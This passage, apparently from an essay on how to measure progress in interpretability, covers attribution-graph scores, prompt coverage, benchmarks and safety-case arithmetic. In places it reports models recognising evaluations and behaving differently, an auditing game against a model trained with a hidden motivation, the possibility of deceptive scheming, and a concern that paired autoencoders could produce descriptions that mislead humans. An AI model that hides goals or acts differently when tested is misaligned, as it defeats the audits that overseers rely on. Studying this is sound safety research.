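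All these calculations assume the prompts are independent, but variations on one template are related. Suppose 200 prompts consist of 20 templates with 10 variations each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The sample is then only as informative as about 54 independent prompts, and the margin of error grows from 6 points to nearly 12. The 100 capitals questions that Patel and colleagues used are an extreme case, because they all have the same two-step structure.

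### From curated prompts to ordinary use

The success rate depends on which prompts are tested. Birardi and Paulo provide the clearest published evidence of how much this matters. Using the same model, program and definition of success throughout, they got a success rate of 73% for questions about state capitals and 19% for questions about paintings. All four of their question types are short and factual, so success rates probably vary more across everything people ask a model.

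Invented numbers show what this could do to an overall rate.

| Kind of prompt | Success rate | Share of a curated set | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with one crucial token | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Answer copied or selected from the prompt | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Long prompt or long reasoning | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| **Overall success rate** | | **27%** | **9.5%** |

The method works equally well in both columns, but the overall rate falls by about two-thirds. No one outside the companies that run the models knows the real mix of prompts in ordinary use, but it surely includes many of the kinds that Lindsey and colleagues list as failures. Their limit of about 100 tokens would by itself exclude any question that comes with a document or a long conversation.

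Patel and colleagues came closest to testing uncurated text. They drew and annotated graphs for 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, after filtering out those with very predictable next words. A language model then rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top 10 and found two interesting. One was for a passage about a highway that begins to follow "the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage doesn't mention water, and when the researchers let Gemma-2-2B continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River. This suggests that the model represented the river before naming it.

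Two in 1,000 is not a success rate, because nobody read 990 of the graphs and the aim was to find surprises rather than satisfying accounts. But the annotation probably cost about $50, whereas reading 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Annotation at that price could make a large random sample affordable, with people checking a random subset of the graphs instead of only those a program flags as interesting.

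Researchers could also sample each kind of prompt separately and publish a rate for each. Anyone who knew the mix of prompts in a particular use could then calculate the overall rate. Sampling ordinary use directly would be simpler, but if the true rate were 9.5%, 200 prompts would yield only about 19 successes, too few to show which kinds of prompt the method can explain.

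## Whether these figures can track understanding over time

A coverage survey repeated every year or two would show whether people are getting better at explaining what models do. Nobody appears to have run one yet. Groups do publish reconstruction errors and graph scores, but an improvement in these figures over time would not necessarily mean that understanding has improved.

### What a progress measure needs

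A measure of progress should above all track whether people can correctly explain how a model reached its outputs. It should allow comparison between models and between years, since the models people want to explain in 2028 won't be the ones they study now. A second team that repeats the measurement should get about the same number. The number should be hard to raise without a real gain in understanding, because a laboratory that has announced a target has a reason to find the easiest way to reach it. Someone also has to be able to afford to run the measurement more than once.

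These requirements conflict. Human judgement comes closest to measuring understanding, but it is expensive and varies between people. Fixing the model and the prompts makes results comparable across years, but after a few years researchers will have tuned their methods to both, and the model will be obsolete.

| Figure | Tracks understanding? | Comparable across models and years? | Repeatable? | Hard to raise without real gain? | Affordable? |
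|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Loosely: covers MLP outputs, not whether anyone can read the features | Only at the same L0 and normalisation | Yes | No: more active features lower it | Yes |
| Top-1 agreement | Loosely: covers only the final prediction | Only with the same prompts and filter | Yes, with enough prompts | No: later transcoders can learn to cancel earlier errors | Yes |
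| Replacement score | Partly: leaves out attention patterns and inactive features | Only with the same model, prompts and L0 | Yes, with the same transcoder and program | No: shorter paths raise it | Yes, once the transcoder exists |
| Completeness score | Partly: same gaps, and gives partial credit | As above, and programs may average differently | Yes, with the same program | No: depends on L0 and pruning | Yes, once the transcoder exists |
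| Perturbation tests | Fairly well, for the effects tested | Only with the same interventions | Probably | Partly: the method guarantees direct effects | Moderately |
| Prompt coverage | Best of the six | Only with a fixed standard and similar prompts | Unknown | Only with blinded raters and a control group | No: hundreds of hours |

No figure passes every test. The figures that are easy to obtain track understanding loosely, and the one that tracks it best has been estimated only once, roughly, in March 2025.

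### What the scores are good for

Ameisen and colleagues used the graph scores to guide dictionary training and to flag bad prompts. The scores suit both uses because a low score is more informative than a high one. If most of the influence on an answer starts at error nodes, an analyst will struggle to explain that answer from the graph, however good the feature labels are. The analyst may still fail for many other reasons when little of the influence starts there.

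The scores could therefore give a rough upper limit on coverage. Suppose 40% of a random sample of prompts had replacement scores below 0.3. Analysts could then probably not fully explain much more than 60% of the sample, and a fall from 40% to 20% would be encouraging even if nobody had read a graph. The limit is not strict, since Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in graphs that contained error nodes.

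They also make the best case against relying on the scores. They do not treat them as "fundamental quantities to be optimized", and they write that it is "difficult to distill this question to one number". They list three things that matter: whether people can interpret the features and the graph, whether the graph is sufficient to explain the behaviour, and whether the model really uses the mechanisms shown. Improving one of these can make another worse.

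Anthropic researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found none, and each candidate fired on only some of the prompts. Features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary therefore raises the replacement score but gives analysts narrower features, and an explanation built from those features for one prompt may not apply to another.

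Features can also be mislabelled. Ameisen and colleagues count the gap between what people think a feature represents and what it actually represents as a major source of error, and say their interpretations are typically much too coarse. Error nodes don't capture this gap, so mislabelling every feature in a graph would not change its scores.

### If researchers go back to neurons

Comparing scores over time also depends on researchers continuing to use the same kind of unit, and in November 2026 several researchers argued for a change. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. Much of the belief in superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and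 weak tools, and reports that with ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

There is some support from language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

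If this holds up, the graph scores lose their meaning, because a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has no error nodes and both scores equal 1. A chart of replacement scores would jump to its maximum in the year researchers switched to neurons, whether or not anyone understood more. Researchers would still need to check whether the descriptions of neurons are right. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this partly by using a description to simulate how the neuron fires. Prompt coverage and predictions about the model's final answer would remain usable after the switch, because neither depends on which unit the graph is built from.

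### Loss measured in compute

In 2024, researchers commonly reported how much a sparse autoencoder damaged a model as a percentage of "loss recovered", where 100% is the model's original loss and 0% is its loss after setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that almost any autoencoder scores well by comparison. For example, if the original loss is 2.0, zeroing raises it to 12 and the autoencoder raises it to 2.5, the autoencoder recovers 95%.

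Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, argued for converting the damage into training compute instead. Loss falls with compute $C$ roughly as

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If a replacement raises the loss from $L$ to $L'$, the damaged model is worth a fraction

$$\left(\frac{L-E}{L'-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

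of the original's compute. Take $\alpha = 0.15$ and a rise in loss of 0.2. For a weak model whose loss is 2.0 above the floor, the fraction is 53%. For a strong model only 0.5 above it, the same rise leaves 11%. This is what a comparison across years needs, because it stops a fixed rise in loss from looking equally harmless as models improve.

Gao and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq put the usual figure for an autoencoder at just one layer below 10%, or even below 1%.

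Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, objected in the same thread that the right curve is hard to find. In the example above, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 would turn 11% into 19%. Bushnaq and colleagues later avoided fitting a curve by comparing a damaged model with earlier checkpoints of the same model. But the measure still concerns predictions, not mechanisms.

### Benchmarks and resampling

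Circuit benchmarks test mechanisms more directly. Mueller and colleagues (2025) built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks, five models and two tracks. In one track, a method must find the components and connections that matter for a task, and the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour survives without the rest. It combines results over many circuit sizes, so researchers can't report only the size that favours their method. In the other track, a method must locate a variable that the task is known to involve. A method trained with labels did best there, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw neurons.

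Such a benchmark needs few resources, is repeatable, and leaves little room for generous interpretation. Its weakness is that researchers chose the tasks because they already had a good idea of what the answer should involve, so a method can improve on them for years without improving on the prompts people actually write.

Benchmarks also need to show that a result would come out the same on another sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some regions seemed to respond. Similarly, several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers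 to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

An earlier study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied this idea to EAP-IG, a leading method for finding circuits. They resampled the inputs, paraphrased the prompts and varied the settings, and the circuits changed a great deal. Such changes are easy to underestimate. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 have 140 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is only 43%.

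An attribution graph can look more stable than it is because the same prompt and transcoder always produce the same graph. The fair test is to train a second transcoder from a different random start, or reword the prompt, and see whether an analyst reaches the same explanation. A transcoder trained on a model with random weights would also be a useful control. If its graphs scored 0.5, a score of 0.6 on the real model would be much less impressive.

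### Success on practical tasks

The last group of rival measures tests whether a tool helps people do something, without assessing the mechanism. In the joint study of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues warned that benchmarks can be a poor proxy for understanding and suggested "auditing games", in which investigators try to discover a secret that somebody has trained into a model. They also proposed timing how long it takes to get from a surprising behaviour to a correct, tested explanation. This measure would be appealing because it includes all the hours that a graph score leaves out.

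Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives results from one such game. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents played the auditor without access to the data that had implanted the motivation. They found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that turns activations into text, and less than 3% of the time without that tool, even when they had other interpretability tools.

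A win rate has a clear meaning and is scored against a known right answer. But it can rise even if the tools stay the same, because a more capable auditor would win more often. To compare win rates over several years, researchers would have to keep using an old auditor or rerun the old tools with each new one. An auditor can also discover the model's motivation without knowing anything about how the model computes it.

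Task results reveal things that a single reconstruction figure cannot. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's work, Nanda describes early 2024 as a period of improving "pretty mediocre metrics" for sparse autoencoders without learning much. When the team switched to practical tasks, it found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes were better at detecting a concept the researchers could already name.

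### Tools that turn activations into text

The tool in the auditing game, a natural language autoencoder, uses two extra copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

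Only some of the figures for attribution graphs apply to such a tool.

- Reconstruction error applies, but to the activation itself. It doesn't measure how well anything imitates an MLP.
- Output agreement could apply, if researchers put the rebuilt activation back into the model and compared its predictions.
- L0 has no counterpart, except perhaps the length of the description.
- The replacement and completeness scores don't apply, because there is no graph and there are no error nodes.
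- Prompt coverage could apply, provided that analysts confirmed each description by some other method.

Low reconstruction error is even weaker evidence here than it is for a transcoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle settle on wording that helps one rebuild the activation but misleads a human. They also find that descriptions grow more informative during training, which counts against the worst version of this worry. But descriptions can include invented details, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" for a text that didn't contain it. A false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch than an error like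 this, which a reader can check against the text.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, judge an improved version by how reliably it reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas prompt. This test is sensible when researchers already know the intermediate step, but it is a poor measure of how much remains unexplained.

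### The dispute over the goal

Which figure is worth tracking depends on what interpretability is for, and the main laboratories have changed their minds about that. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The goal includes no list of those problems, so no one can measure what share of them is detected. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, repeats the target. It also states that researchers understand less than 5% of the computation in frontier models, but none of the measures described above could produce that percentage.

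Google DeepMind's team was the first to change direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues announced that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that they would measure progress on practical tasks. Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in tests of misalignment, partly because it identified them as tests. Researchers computed the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference from the model's activations let them test it properly without analysing any circuit. Nanda's team now aims to check its exploratory work against an objective task after about two weeks.

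Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher behind the GPT-4 autoencoder result, defended the goal of full understanding the same month. He argued that some hypotheses, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming, predict the same outward behaviour, and that properly understanding the mechanism is the best way to tell them apart. He also thought the field was making more progress towards that understanding than its critics acknowledged.

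On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed its priorities. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, an approach that produced attribution graphs. It now puts more weight on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team made this change because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and because recent incidents of bad behaviour need investigating. Fully explaining models' mechanisms has also proved difficult, while turning activations into text has proved tractable. Monitors based on such tools already run in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

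In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hope to achieve the ambitious goal of reading a network like a computer program, though their model has only one layer. Cammarata thinks the outlook for large models is far better than it seemed.

The two camps disagree about how much the unexplained remainder matters. Gao wants to drive it towards zero, so some kind of completeness figure is the natural measure, whatever its faults. To someone trying to catch bad behaviour next year, the remainder matters only if it contains that behaviour. Both positions are reasonable, but the second now has most of the institutional support. As a result, fewer groups will probably publish graph scores, and the series of scores will probably end before anyone has settled how to interpret it.

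### A sample milestone

A goal with a deadline and a standard to beat can be checked. In February 2026 Anthropic undertook to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing the method with the bug bounty on its biological weapons classifiers. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic judged its own success.

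A milestone for attribution graphs could look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

> By 31 December 2028, a team will explain at least 35% of 330 outputs of Gemma 3 27B. An outside group will draw the prompts at random from unpublished conversations, let the model reply, and pick one token at random from those in each reply that the model predicted with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model may have at most 250 active features per token, summed over layers. An output counts as explained only if (1) its unpruned graph has a replacement score of at least 0.6; (2) at least four of five predictions, written in advance, about how interventions will change the original model's answer come true, with attention patterns free to change; and (3) two blinded raters accept that the team's account, written within two hours, shows which of the rival explanations is right. A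 control group that sees only the prompt and the output must pass the second and third tests on no more than 20% of outputs. The team will publish every result.

| Term | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| Named model | Moving to an easier model |
| Random, unpublished prompts | Choosing flattering prompts, or training the transcoder on them |
| Limit on active features | Buying a higher score with a denser graph |
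| Unpruned score | Choosing a convenient pruning threshold |
| Predictions about the final answer | Counting effects that the method guarantees |
| Blinded raters and control group | Crediting the graph with what anyone could guess |
| All three tests on the same output | Adding up successes from different prompts |

The last term matters because published averages for each test would not show what share of outputs passed all three. If 60% passed the score test, 50% the prediction test and 40% the rater test, the share that passed all three could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

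The analyst also has to name the new answer in each prediction. If the analyst only had to choose between "more likely" and "less likely", coin tosses would get at least four out of five predictions right 19% of the time.

The limit on active features doesn't restrict the size of the dictionary, so a team could still raise its score by using narrower features. The replacement score still ignores attention patterns, so only the predictions and the raters might catch an account that depends on those patterns. A team that worked with neurons would pass the score test automatically but might break the limit on active units, in which case the organisers would have to rewrite the rules just as a promising method arrived. By 2028 the model will be old, and success on it may not carry over to the models then in use.

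Random sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one reply out of 10,000, a sample of 330 replies has about a 3% chance of including any such case. A team could meet the milestone without examining the behaviour that people most want explained.

### What a clean result is worth

That limits what these figures can contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, the Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs thought that using their methods to look for problems and finding none would be only modest evidence of safety.

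A short calculation shows how modest. Let $p$ be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a serious hidden problem, and $d$ the chance that the audit finds it if it is there. If auditors never raise a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 20% and the detection rate $d$ is 15%, the top of Anthropic's range in the auditing game, a clean result lowers the probability to 17.5%. If $d$ were 95%, the probability would fall to 1.2%. The replacement score does not appear in the formula, and nobody knows how to convert it into $d$.

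Ten independent audits, each with a 15% chance of finding the problem, would together find it about 80% of the time. Repeating the audit helps less if the audits fail for a shared reason, such as a missing feature or a mechanism that works through attention, because later audits will then miss the same problem.

A single harmful mechanism, confirmed by intervention in the original model, is strong evidence of a problem even if the rest of the graph is error nodes. Attribution graphs can therefore support an argument that a model is unsafe long before they can support an argument that it is safe. To argue that a model is safe, developers would need an estimate of $d$ itself, which they could get by having outsiders plant known problems in copies of the model and counting how many the auditors find. However, problems that arise on their own in training may be harder to detect than planted ones.
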